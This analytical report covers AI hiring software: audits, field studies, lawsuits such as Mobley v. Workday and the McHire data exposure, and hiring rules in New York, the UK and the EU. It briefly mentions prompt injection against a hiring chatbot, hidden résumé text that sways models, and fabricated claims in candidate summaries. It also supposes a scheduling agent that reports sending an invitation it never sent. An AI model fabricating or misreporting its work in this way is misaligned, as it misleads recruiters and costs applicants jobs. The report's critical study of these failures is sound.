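A public employment service sees more of hiring than a single employer does, because it handles many vacancies and may keep records of every step. Zhao and Wei describe Galdón-Clavell's 2026 audit of about 497,000 records from such a service. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy and tracks the pair through seven stages, some human and some automated.

Overall, the groups fared about equally. When Galdón-Clavell divided the records further, gaps appeared by salary, by age and in groups defined by more than one characteristic. An invented example shows how a combined group can disappear from the usual figures. Suppose 100 people in each of four groups apply, and the service puts forward these numbers:

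| | Under 45 | 45 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 25 | 15 | 40 of 200 |
| Men | 15 | 25 | 40 of 200 |
| Total | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |

Separate audits by sex and by age each give an impact ratio of 1.0, even though older women get through at 0.6 times the rate of older men. Averaging across salary levels, or across warehouse and finance jobs, can also hide a gap.

Dividing the data into more groups produces more false positives. Two sexes, three age bands and three salary bands make 18 groups, and with seven stages there are 126 rates to compare. If an auditor tests each one at the usual 5% level, about six will look significant by chance even if the process is fair. Many of the groups will also be small. An auditor needs to decide in advance which comparisons matter most, or confirm a surprising gap in new data.

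The records lack information on some candidates' qualifications and on what employers did later. Zhao and Wei point out that the audit therefore cannot separate the effects of the vendor's software, the staff, the data and the order of the stages. A gap for older women might come from a biased model, a caseworker or differences in the jobs they sought.

The data run from 2017 to 2022, before employers used large language models on any scale, so the gaps are not evidence about current systems. The method can still be used on them, but it requires an employer to keep records of each applicant's group, the salary on offer and the outcome of each stage, including for applicants who left the process early.

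### Failures found in live hiring and failures nobody has counted

Data from live hiring confirm some of the problems found in the laboratory and show others that no laboratory test would have found. Several of the most serious problems have not been measured in live hiring.

| Failure | In controlled tests | In live hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants give up or refuse | Invented applicants cannot drop out | 75% did not finish at micro1; 5% refused during the interview at PSG |
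| Interview system breaks down | Not part of the résumé tests | 7% of AI interviews at PSG |
| Unequal recommendations | Small or conflicting gaps, depending on the model and question | Women recommended at 0.70 times men's rate at Jobindex |
| Hidden text in résumés | Can change some models' judgments | About 1% of real résumés; effect on hiring unknown |
| Unsupported claims about a candidate | In 97% of résumés rewritten by one plain pipeline | 7 of 180 skill ratings at micro1; no count for screening summaries |
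| Different result on a second run | 44% of borderline applicants who passed once also failed once, with one model | No published count |
| Wrong invitations or status changes | Frequent failures on difficult office tasks | No published count |

The good results from PSG and micro1 are compatible with the bad ones from the laboratory. An interviewer that asks every question on the list can help recruiters on average, even if models are unreliable when they rewrite a résumé or choose between two similar candidates. The field experiments also measured averages over many applicants. If fabricated details kept one applicant in 200 from getting a job, PSG's offer rate would barely change, and its retention figures would not include those applicants because they never started work.

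None of these studies followed an agent team. PSG's AI held a conversation and handed over a recording, micro1's also produced ratings and a report, and Jobindex's recommendation software produced a list. No study had one agent read another's summary, change an applicant's status and send the rejection. There is therefore no evidence from live hiring to compare with the laboratory results on errors that pass from agent to agent.

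Some of the missing counts would be easy to obtain. An employer could run last month's applications through its screening software again and count how many results change. It could draw 200 summaries at random and have someone check each claim against the original documents. For scheduling, it could compare the agent's reports with the interviewers' calendars and the applicants' inboxes.

Wrongful rejections are harder to count because employers see how the people they hire turn out, but almost never learn how rejected applicants would have done. PSG's trial avoids this problem for the interview as a whole, because random assignment shows that one procedure led to more lasting hires than the other. It cannot identify which rejected applicants would have stayed. To estimate how many good applicants its software ranks too low, an employer would have to interview a random sample of low-ranked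 applicants without telling the interviewers their rankings, and be willing to hire those who do well.

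## Incidents, complaints and lawsuits

Security incidents, complaints and lawsuits reveal some failures that employers do not count. A case report can show that a failure happened and how, but not how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed. The researchers at PSG could calculate a failure rate because they knew how many interviews there had been, but a lawsuit does not provide such a total.

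The small number of lawsuits does not prove that failures are rare. Experts cited by Reuters think that many applicants don't know when an employer uses AI, and that suing over such new technology is complicated (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Reuters report carried in Claims Journal, 2026).

Court rulings can also sound more conclusive than they are. Many rulings in these cases decide a motion to dismiss, in which a company argues that the lawsuit would fail even if every allegation were true. Bussing calls such a motion "basically a legal 'So what?'" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. If the judge denies the motion, the case continues, but the allegations are still unproven.

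| Case | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| McHire | Access to the records of people who applied to McDonald's restaurants | The vendor acknowledged the fault and fixed it |
| D.K.'s complaint against Intuit and HireVue | An automated video interview with a deaf employee | Allegations, which both companies deny |
| Mobley v. Workday | Discrimination by screening software | Rulings on which claims may proceed, none on whether the software discriminates |
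| Kistler v. Eightfold | Undisclosed reports on applicants | Allegations; the company has asked the court to dismiss the case |

### The McHire security failure

More than 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through the website McHire, according to Computing's *McDonald's AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants' details*. Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai, collects applicants' personal information and shift preferences and gives them a personality test. In 2025, complaints on Reddit about the bot prompted security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry to examine the site.

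HotHardware's *Super-Size Security Fail* reports that they first tried prompt injection, but the chatbot resisted it. They then got in through an account with the password "123456" and found that the site would show them applicant records they had no right to see. Communications of the ACM calls this fault an insecure direct object reference. The program looks up whichever record a user asks for without checking that the user is allowed to see it.

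The records included names, email addresses, phone numbers, home addresses and personality tests. The 64 million records may represent fewer people, because someone who applied to several restaurants could have several records. The figure counts the records the researchers could have opened. McDonald's said that they viewed only five and that the problem was resolved on the day it told Paradox to act. These statements don't establish whether anyone else had gained access the same way earlier.

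Paradox acknowledged the findings and said the failure was an isolated incident that had not affected its other customers. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that recent security breaches involving Paradox employees in Vietnam complicate that account.

A vendor can therefore protect its chatbot well against manipulation and still expose all the data the chatbot has collected. The missing check belonged in the application around the model, as does the check on a manager who asks for an exception. Agent teams need more of these checks because each agent that reads or changes applicants' records is another way to reach those records.

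*Computing* reports that some applicants also got stuck in a loop with the chatbot, Olivia. An applicant stuck in a loop cannot finish applying, so she is never rejected. If the employer's records list her application only as "incomplete", they won't distinguish her from the many people who lose interest.

### A deaf employee's video interview

D.K., whose lawyers identify her only by her initials, is a deaf Pawnee woman who communicates in American Sign Language and in English with a deaf accent. She had worked seasonally for the financial software company Intuit since 2019, with good reviews and bonuses, and her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion to seasonal manager, according to New England Biz Law Update's *Deaf woman alleges AI bias in video interview process* (2025). The application required an automated video interview on the vendor HireVue's platform. She did not get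 the promotion.

On 19 March 2025, D.K.'s lawyers filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They allege that the interview put her at a disadvantage in two ways, first by making the questions hard for her to understand. HR Dive reports that she had asked for captions written by a person so that she could follow the instructions and questions, and she alleges that Intuit refused.

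The second was making her answers understood. Public Justice, one of the organisations representing her, says on its page *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue* that HireVue's platform plays recorded questions, then films and transcribes the applicant's replies. Her lawyers argue that the transcription makes more mistakes with accented speech, including a deaf accent. If so, a good answer could be transcribed badly, and any evaluation based on the transcript would carry the error forward, as in the résumé pipelines.

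D.K. received feedback that she should "practice active listening". In an account published by the ACLU of Maine, she calls this comment ignorant and deeply offensive.

Both companies have denied the allegations. The complaint asks an agency to investigate; it doesn't establish that Intuit refused a reasonable request or that the software caused the result. D.K. can describe her own request and interview from experience. But the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) alleges on "information and belief" that Intuit's use of HireVue keeps other qualified disabled or non-white applicants out of jobs. Lawyers use this phrase for something they believe but don't know at first hand.

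An investigator could test part of D.K.'s claim if the recording still exists. Someone used to deaf speech could write down what she said, count the words that the software's transcript got wrong, and have assessors score both versions without knowing which is which. If the corrected transcript scored much higher, the transcription would be a likely cause of a low rating. The test would not account for the missing captions, because D.K. might have given different answers if she could have followed the questions properly.

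Someone who reviews the recording after the interview may notice a bad transcript, but she cannot recover an answer that the applicant never had a fair chance to give. The employer therefore has to deal with a request for captions before the interview starts, and the request has to reach someone with the authority to change the format. An applicant whose only contact is a chatbot or an automatic invitation may have nobody to ask.

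### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 over the screening software it supplies to employers. The case has not reached trial, but it has produced the most detailed US rulings on when a vendor can be responsible for discrimination in hiring.

#### Mobley's account

Judge Rita Lin summarised Mobley's allegations in an early ruling in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024). Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites and been hired for none of them, although he met the requirements.

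One of these jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already a contractor. The qualifications allegedly matched those for his contract role, but the company rejected him the next month. He also applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

Mobley's résumé shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so software could infer his race and approximate age. Many of the jobs required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. He alleges that people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on such tests.

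A run of rejections cannot prove discrimination. If each application had an independent 2% chance of success, about 13% of people who sent 100 applications would be rejected every time (0.98¹⁰⁰). A rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation, but not necessarily AI, since a fixed rule that rejects anyone who answers "no" to a required question works just as quickly. To show adverse impact, Mobley needs to compare how the software treats large numbers of older and younger applicants.

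#### The vendor as the employer's agent

Here, "agent" has its legal meaning of a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf, not software that chooses its own steps. US discrimination laws apply mainly to employers, and Workday argued that they do not cover software vendors.

Lin disagreed in July 2024. The laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and appeals courts elsewhere had applied this to outside companies that take over a traditional employer function, such as hiring. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers handed over this function by letting its software reject some applicants and advance others.

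Workday replied that the word "agent" makes only the employer liable for what its agent does. It cited an appeals court decision that individual supervisors are not personally liable. Lin answered that the decision protected individual employees with limited resources, whom employers control closely. Workday is a large company, and its customers allegedly do not have such close control over its software.

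She also described a vendor that secretly builds its software to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers that use it don't know, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the vendor could not be liable as their agent, it seems nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. His remaining federal claims allege adverse impact, which does not require intent. Lin is a trial judge, so her ruling does not bind other courts.

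A vendor of hiring software is not always the employer's agent. Some software only applies the employer's own criteria, and Lin compared it to a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and ignores the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible.

Language models make this line harder to draw because, as Roy and colleagues found, they may give some requirements more weight than others without being asked to. A scorer that does this is doing more than a spreadsheet would, even if the employer wrote all the requirements.

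#### The age-discrimination collective

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to sue together in a collective action. A collective action covers only people who sign up, whereas a typical class action for damages covers everyone who does not opt out. Her order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) opened the action to people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations".

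Workday objected that nobody could belong to the group because it makes no recommendations. Judge Lin noted that Workday's website advertised AI-driven job recommendations. She ruled that an applicant belongs to the group if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application and the result was not a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically.

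Suppose Ben and Carla, both 52, apply for the same job. Workday's software compares Ben's skills with the job posting and reports a "low" match to the employer. Carla fails the employer's requirement for a driving licence. Ben could join the collective, but Carla could not on the basis of this application, because the software only applied the employer's rule. Lin left open whether a "good" match, one step below "strong", would also count as a denied recommendation.

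Ben's alleged injury is that he had to compete on unequal terms, which is enough to ask the court to stop the practice. The order does not require him to show that he would have got the job, but his qualifications may matter if he wants money for a lost job.

The judge applied a lenient standard at this stage, similar to the one for a motion to dismiss. The order let the plaintiffs notify other applicants, and Workday could challenge the collective again after both sides had exchanged evidence.

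Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period. This figure does not measure how many people its AI harmed, because it includes rejections in which the AI played no part, and one person may have sent hundreds of applications. *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks, 2026) announced a deadline of 7 March 2026 for joining the collective. Only a tiny share of the people who might be eligible had joined by then. The collective has somewhat more than 15,000 members, but its size is little evidence of the extent of the harm either way.

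#### The June 2026 ruling

Mobley and three other plaintiffs later added claims under California's employment discrimination law. Workday argued that this law should not cover people who neither live in the state nor applied for jobs there. On 22 June 2026, Lin let the claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs had alleged enough of a connection to California, because Workday designs and runs the screening tools from its headquarters there. Under California law, the vendor can also be directly liable for its own part in the process, whether or not each employer is liable.

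If the reasoning holds, a vendor based in California may have to answer under the state's law for rejections across the country.

Lin also allowed a disability claim by one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who has asthma and survived cancer. Hughes alleges that the software can pick up indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery. Removing any mention of a disability from a résumé would not remove these signs. The court has not decided whether Workday's software responds to them.

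Two other additions failed because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to make them. One was a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and the other was a claim that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the disputed methods in its own hiring. Lin therefore did not decide whether either claim had merit.

Workday calls the lawsuit's claims false. It told HR Dive that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes" and that its tools use only job qualifications, not protected traits. But a tool that never receives an applicant's age can still disadvantage older applicants if it gives weight to something that varies with age. Workday also says it rigorously tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups.

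#### The attempt to break up the case

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to dissolve the age collective, so that each member would have to sue separately. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent much larger nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It argues that each employer chooses whether to switch on the AI features and how to use them, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. It also says that for the overwhelming majority of the collective's members, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

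Workday's most specific argument is that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on one of the disputed features. It says 112 of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had done so and nearly 500 had not. By that count, fewer than one in five of these employers used the features, which weakens the inference that a rejection through a Workday site probably came from Workday's AI.

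Most applications end in rejection or silence everywhere, so finding the same kinds of outcome with the AI features on and off does not show that the features have no effect. The rates matter more. If older applicants advanced at 0.8 times the rate of younger ones where the features were off, and at 0.6 times where they were on, the software would be a plausible cause of the difference. Similar ratios in both groups would point towards the employers or the mix of applicants. Employers that switch on AI may also differ in other ways, so comparing the same employers before and after they did so would give better evidence.

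The plaintiffs do not seem to have such an analysis for age. Workday says that their expert did not study age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. This is a serious gap in an age-discrimination case, but it may be possible to fill. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years and work histories could often stand in for age.

These are one side's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. Lin is due to hear both matters on 9 March 2027. The radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) also gives March 2027 for the class-action hearing, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

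#### The products at issue

The November filings cover three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting. Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two different companies built them and trained them on different data.

The court documents describe Candidate Skills Match as AI that extracts and compares skills, but they do not identify it as a large language model. The period at issue starts in 2020, about three years before such models began to spread in recruitment software. The case therefore offers no evidence about how often agent teams discriminate. It is legally relevant to them because the theory about vendors depends on the software's role in a decision, not on the kind of model it uses.

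### Kistler v. Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the recruitment software company Eightfold AI on 20 January 2026. They argue that the company produces secret reports on applicants, and that a law written for credit and background checks gives people the right to see and correct such reports. This claim does not require them to show that the software discriminates.

Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) describes Eightfold's scorer as a proprietary large language model that ranks candidates for employers. That makes it closer to agent teams than Workday's disputed features are.

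#### Why a score might be a consumer report

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a "consumer report" can cover a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics as well as their credit, if a company in the business of compiling such information supplies it to an employer for a hiring decision. A traditional background check is the usual example.

According to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), the plaintiffs want the court to treat Eightfold's "Match Score" the same way. They allege that Eightfold gathers data from online sources, including social media profiles, and sells the resulting rankings to large employers. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) names Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer among Eightfold's customers. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over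 Data Use* (2026), the software also gives people labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reviews their application.

If the plaintiffs are right, an employer would need an applicant's written permission before obtaining such a report. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer would have to give her a copy and an explanation of her rights. She could also ask Eightfold for her file and dispute mistakes in it, which the company would normally have to investigate within 30 days.

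At present, if the software recorded that Rosa had handled wages for 6 people instead of 60, she would probably never find out. With these rights, she could see the error and ask for a correction before the hospital group turned her down. The correction might still come too late, because the law does not generally require an employer to hold the job open during a dispute.

A score would be harder to dispute than a fact. Rosa can prove how many people she paid, but she cannot easily prove that 6.8 out of 10 should have been 7.5, or that she is not an introvert. Rosa must be sent a copy of a report when an employer is about to act against her because of it. It is unclear how the rules would apply when a recruiter reads only the top 20 files and may never have looked at hers.

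#### Eightfold's reply

In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It says it makes software that employers build into their own HR systems, and that the law does not apply to software that analyses information applicants provide for an employer's internal use (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)).

Whether the vendor resembles a background-check company depends largely on where the information comes from and who controls it. If the hospital group uses a program to score the résumé that Rosa sent, the program looks like a tool for reading applications. If the vendor adds information from elsewhere, keeps a profile of Rosa and uses it for several employers, the vendor looks more like a background-check company. The two sides describe the product differently, and a ruling on a motion to dismiss would not settle which description is accurate.

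The case began in a California state court and moved to federal court in March 2026. On 1 October, Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still treated it as an unresolved test of the law. No court appears to have ruled on Eightfold's motion since then.

### What applicants cannot find out

Workday may be right that there is no evidence of scoring for most members of the collective, but applicants could hardly have collected that evidence themselves. They do not normally learn from a rejection email which features the employer had switched on, what score they received or whether anyone opened their file.

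Workday and its customers are better placed than applicants to find out how AI assessed an application. At a hearing in 2025, Workday acknowledged that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, can look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match result. Its contracts restrict access to applicants' data but make an exception for court orders. An applicant may therefore have to file a lawsuit to get the information that would show whether she has a claim.

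A lawsuit may not reveal how a vendor tested its software. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated them and used the results. Workday can still tell the public that it tests rigorously, but the plaintiffs cannot use those data to check the claim.

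The harms that become public are therefore probably the easiest to notice. Carroll and Curry could demonstrate the data exposure at McHire without knowing how the software had treated any applicant. D.K. knew she had asked for captions, and the remark about listening gave her a reason to question the evaluation.

An applicant gets no such clue when an evaluation contains a fabrication, and none of these four cases establishes that anyone missed out on a job because of one. A scheduling agent's mistake can be just as hard to notice. If the agent reports that it has invited Rosa to an interview but never sends the message, the recruiter will think she did not reply, and Rosa will think the hospital group was not interested.

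## Official audits and the laws on automated hiring

Applicants can rarely find out on their own whether software treated them unfairly. Some governments therefore require employers to test the software, tell applicants about it or let a person review its decisions. New York City has enforced such a law since July 2023, and state auditors have examined how well the city enforces it.

### New York City's Local Law 144

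The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law applies to jobs based at an office in the city, including remote jobs attached to one, and covers every stage of screening, not just the final choice. The employer, rather than the vendor, is responsible for ensuring the audit happens, although many vendors could arrange one audit for all their customers.

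The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The ratios compare groups' selection rates if the tool selects people, or their scoring rates if it gives scores. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median of all applicants.

Scoring above the median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 250 men and 250 women apply for a job, and 125 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the recruiter reads only the 20 highest-scoring applications and 16 of them are from men, she reads women's applications at a quarter of the rate of men's.

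The audit also leaves out age and disability, so it would not detect the age bias that Bone and colleagues found in all ten of their models. Auditors normally have to use data from real applicants, and they may pool data from several employers, even if those employers hire for different kinds of jobs. Opposite gaps in warehouse and finance jobs could then cancel out. If applicants do not state their race or sex, auditors may not guess it. They leave those applicants out of the ratios and report how many there were.

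Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice, but a general notice on its careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the law does not require the employer to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" of the tool, which overstates the city's rule. Disability law may still entitle an applicant to an accommodation.

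New York City's Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a bad audit result. In the city's example calculation, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 12 of 16 Hispanic men but only 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median. The impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

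#### Tools that only assist

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rule, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a person's judgment. Proskauer, a law firm, calls this definition narrow.

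Suppose the hospital group gives an AI score 40% of the weight in its decision, and a work sample and a reference 30% each. The law covers the score. If the weights are instead 30%, 35% and 35%, the law does not cover it. A score with half the weight can also fall outside the law if a manager's rating has the other half, because neither outweighs the other.

The weight officially given to the software's recommendations may have little to do with their actual influence. Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues were free to ignore the recommendations but usually followed even severely biased ones. An employer could honestly describe such software as one input among several and conclude that it needs no audit.

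Rosa's ranking of 143rd is harder to classify. A recruiter who opens only the first 20 files relies on the ranking alone to exclude the other 480 people, which seems to meet the first test. The employer could reply that it chose among the 20 on other grounds. The rule does not address this.

Several parts of an agent team probably fall outside the law, however much they influence hiring. The law does not cover sourcing because it protects only people who have applied for a specific job. It also excludes tools that only convert a résumé from a PDF or transcribe an interview, even though a bad transcript can misrepresent a good answer. The rule's examples of covered output are scores, tags, recommendations and rankings. They do not include a written summary without a recommendation, although Nghiem and colleagues showed that the wording of a summary can change a later score.

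Vendors can also avoid the law openly, by switching a function off. Dayforce, for example, displays no candidate grades for New York City residents.

### The state comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its law on automated hiring between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors interviewed city officials, examined procedures and complaint records, and made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for information and complaints. They also rechecked the published bias audits of 32 companies that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had already reviewed.

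According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls to the complaint system went to the wrong place and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Their firm sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

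Among the 32 companies, the department had found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. One company may account for several of the 17, and the comptroller did not establish that each was an actual violation.

All 32 companies had published an audit, so this review could not identify employers that had ignored the law altogether. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company doesn't use a covered tool, has decided its tool falls outside the definition, or is breaking the law.

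The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. This is not very reassuring, because most test complaints never reached the department. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised better handling of complaints and more technical help with reviewing audits, but declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

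Enforcement may be getting stronger under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* reported that the department had gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making was among its early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list any automated employment decision tools they use.

### Two reports from the UK regulator

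The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published two reports on recruitment software. The first is based on audits of vendors and the second on conversations with employers.

#### The 2024 audit of vendors

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited developers and suppliers of AI tools for sourcing, screening and selection, with the companies' agreement. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools* reports 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The ICO (2024) states that the companies accepted all the recommendations at least in part.

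BCLP's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that some tools inferred an applicant's gender or ethnicity from their name, and some let recruiters filter out people with protected characteristics. Inferring ethnicity can help check for bias when applicants have not stated it. But a guess from a name is often wrong, and the vendor then holds sensitive information that the applicant never provided. New York prohibits such guesses in bias audits, which avoids this problem but leaves many people out of the figures.

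The auditors also found too little testing for accuracy and unnecessary collection of personal data. According to A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment*, several vendors mistakenly called themselves processors, which are companies that handle data on a customer's instructions. They were actually controllers, which decide why and how to use the data and have more legal duties.

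The number of recommendations does not measure how many violations occurred or how many applicants were harmed. Zhao and Wei caution that such audits can reveal how systems fail in practice but may omit vendor names and model details. The audits excluded generative AI, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* notes, so they are not evidence about teams of language-model agents.

#### The 2026 interviews with employers

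The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in spring 2026, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that spoke to it voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. It was not an audit or an investigation, and the ICO did not examine what happened to individual applicants. Employers with something to hide could decline to take part, so actual practice may be worse than the report suggests.

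Most of the employers believed their software only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, which give applicants extra rights under UK law. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She reads the green candidates' files, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of the red candidates solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button to reject them.

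A person is meaningfully involved in a decision only if they can influence it before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO applies this test to each candidate at each stage. A recruiter who read only Rosa's competitors' files, however carefully, would not be meaningfully involved in her rejection. For low-ranked applicants, this test is much stricter than one that only requires a person to make the final choice.

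Meaningful human review also takes a lot of time. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At three minutes per file, a meaningful review of every applicant would take 500 hours. The ICO does not insist on this, and an employer may instead accept that some of its decisions are automated and provide the safeguards the law requires.

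Few of the employers had those safeguards, because they did not think they were making automated decisions. Their privacy notices were often too general, and many employers had not fully assessed their results for bias. However, many already had ordinary procedures for challenging a rejection, and the ICO saw no one using AI to detect emotions in video interviews.

The ICO excludes simple yes-or-no screening questions from its definition of an automated decision. If an applicant answers that she has never worked in a hospital and a fixed rule rejects her, the software has not evaluated her, so the special safeguards do not apply. She is still rejected, as she could be by a model, and the requirement for hospital experience may be as mistaken as a model's judgment.

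The ICO called on businesses to review their use of automated decisions in recruitment and make sure the right protections are in place, according to Business News Wales' *ICO Report Highlights Safeguards for Automated Decision-Making in Hiring Process* (2026). The ICO also consulted on new guidance until the end of May. In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe expected the final version later in 2026, followed by a code of practice that the ICO is legally required to write.

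### What UK law now allows

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made solely automated decisions easier to justify. Employers previously needed the applicant's explicit consent, a contract that made automation necessary, or specific legal authority. Those limits now apply only when a decision uses special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) tells applicants that software may reject them before a recruiter reviews their application.

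In return, the employer must tell the applicant about the automated decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These rights help only if she knows about them and the reviewer looks at the original evidence. If an extraction error has removed Rosa's payroll experience from her record, a reviewer who reads only that record will probably agree with the software.

### The European Union

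The EU regulates hiring software through two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers decisions about individuals. The AI Act regulates the systems themselves, but its main duties for hiring software do not apply yet.

#### Why hiring software counts as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that the EU considers high-risk. It includes systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. According to the Act's recitals, such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's text with this year's changes.

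A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. A scheduler that finds a free hour in three calendars might qualify. A listed system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal aspects such as their likely performance at work, is always high-risk. A résumé scorer therefore stays in the category even if a recruiter makes every decision. Unlike coverage under New York's law, the EU classification does not depend on how much weight the score has.

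#### Duties of vendors and employers

The vendor has to manage risks throughout the system's life, check its data for possible bias, document how the system works and test its accuracy. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it. For hiring systems, the vendor assesses its own compliance, so the Act does not require an independent bias audit like New York's.

The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. A separate article gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

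The division of duties changes if an employer builds its own screener. If the hospital group writes a prompt for a general-purpose chat model and starts scoring résumés with it, it is putting the model to a high-risk use that the developer did not intend. The hospital group can then become the provider itself and take on the vendor's duties. An HR department might do this without realising that its legal duties have changed.

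Article 14, on human oversight, names automation bias and requires that reviewers be able to guard against it, understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article does not require a person to review every application, and it sets no minimum time per file or target for how many errors reviewers should catch. A vendor could provide a clear display and an override button, and the employer could still give its reviewers only 18 seconds per file. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that satisfies the employer's own duty.

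#### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the date for hiring systems and other uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027, as Mondaq reports. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises businesses to update their plans.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most systems that infer emotions in the workplace from biometric data such as faces and voices. The European Commission's guidelines extend this ban to systems used on job candidates. An interview agent that rated a candidate's enthusiasm from facial expressions would probably be illegal.

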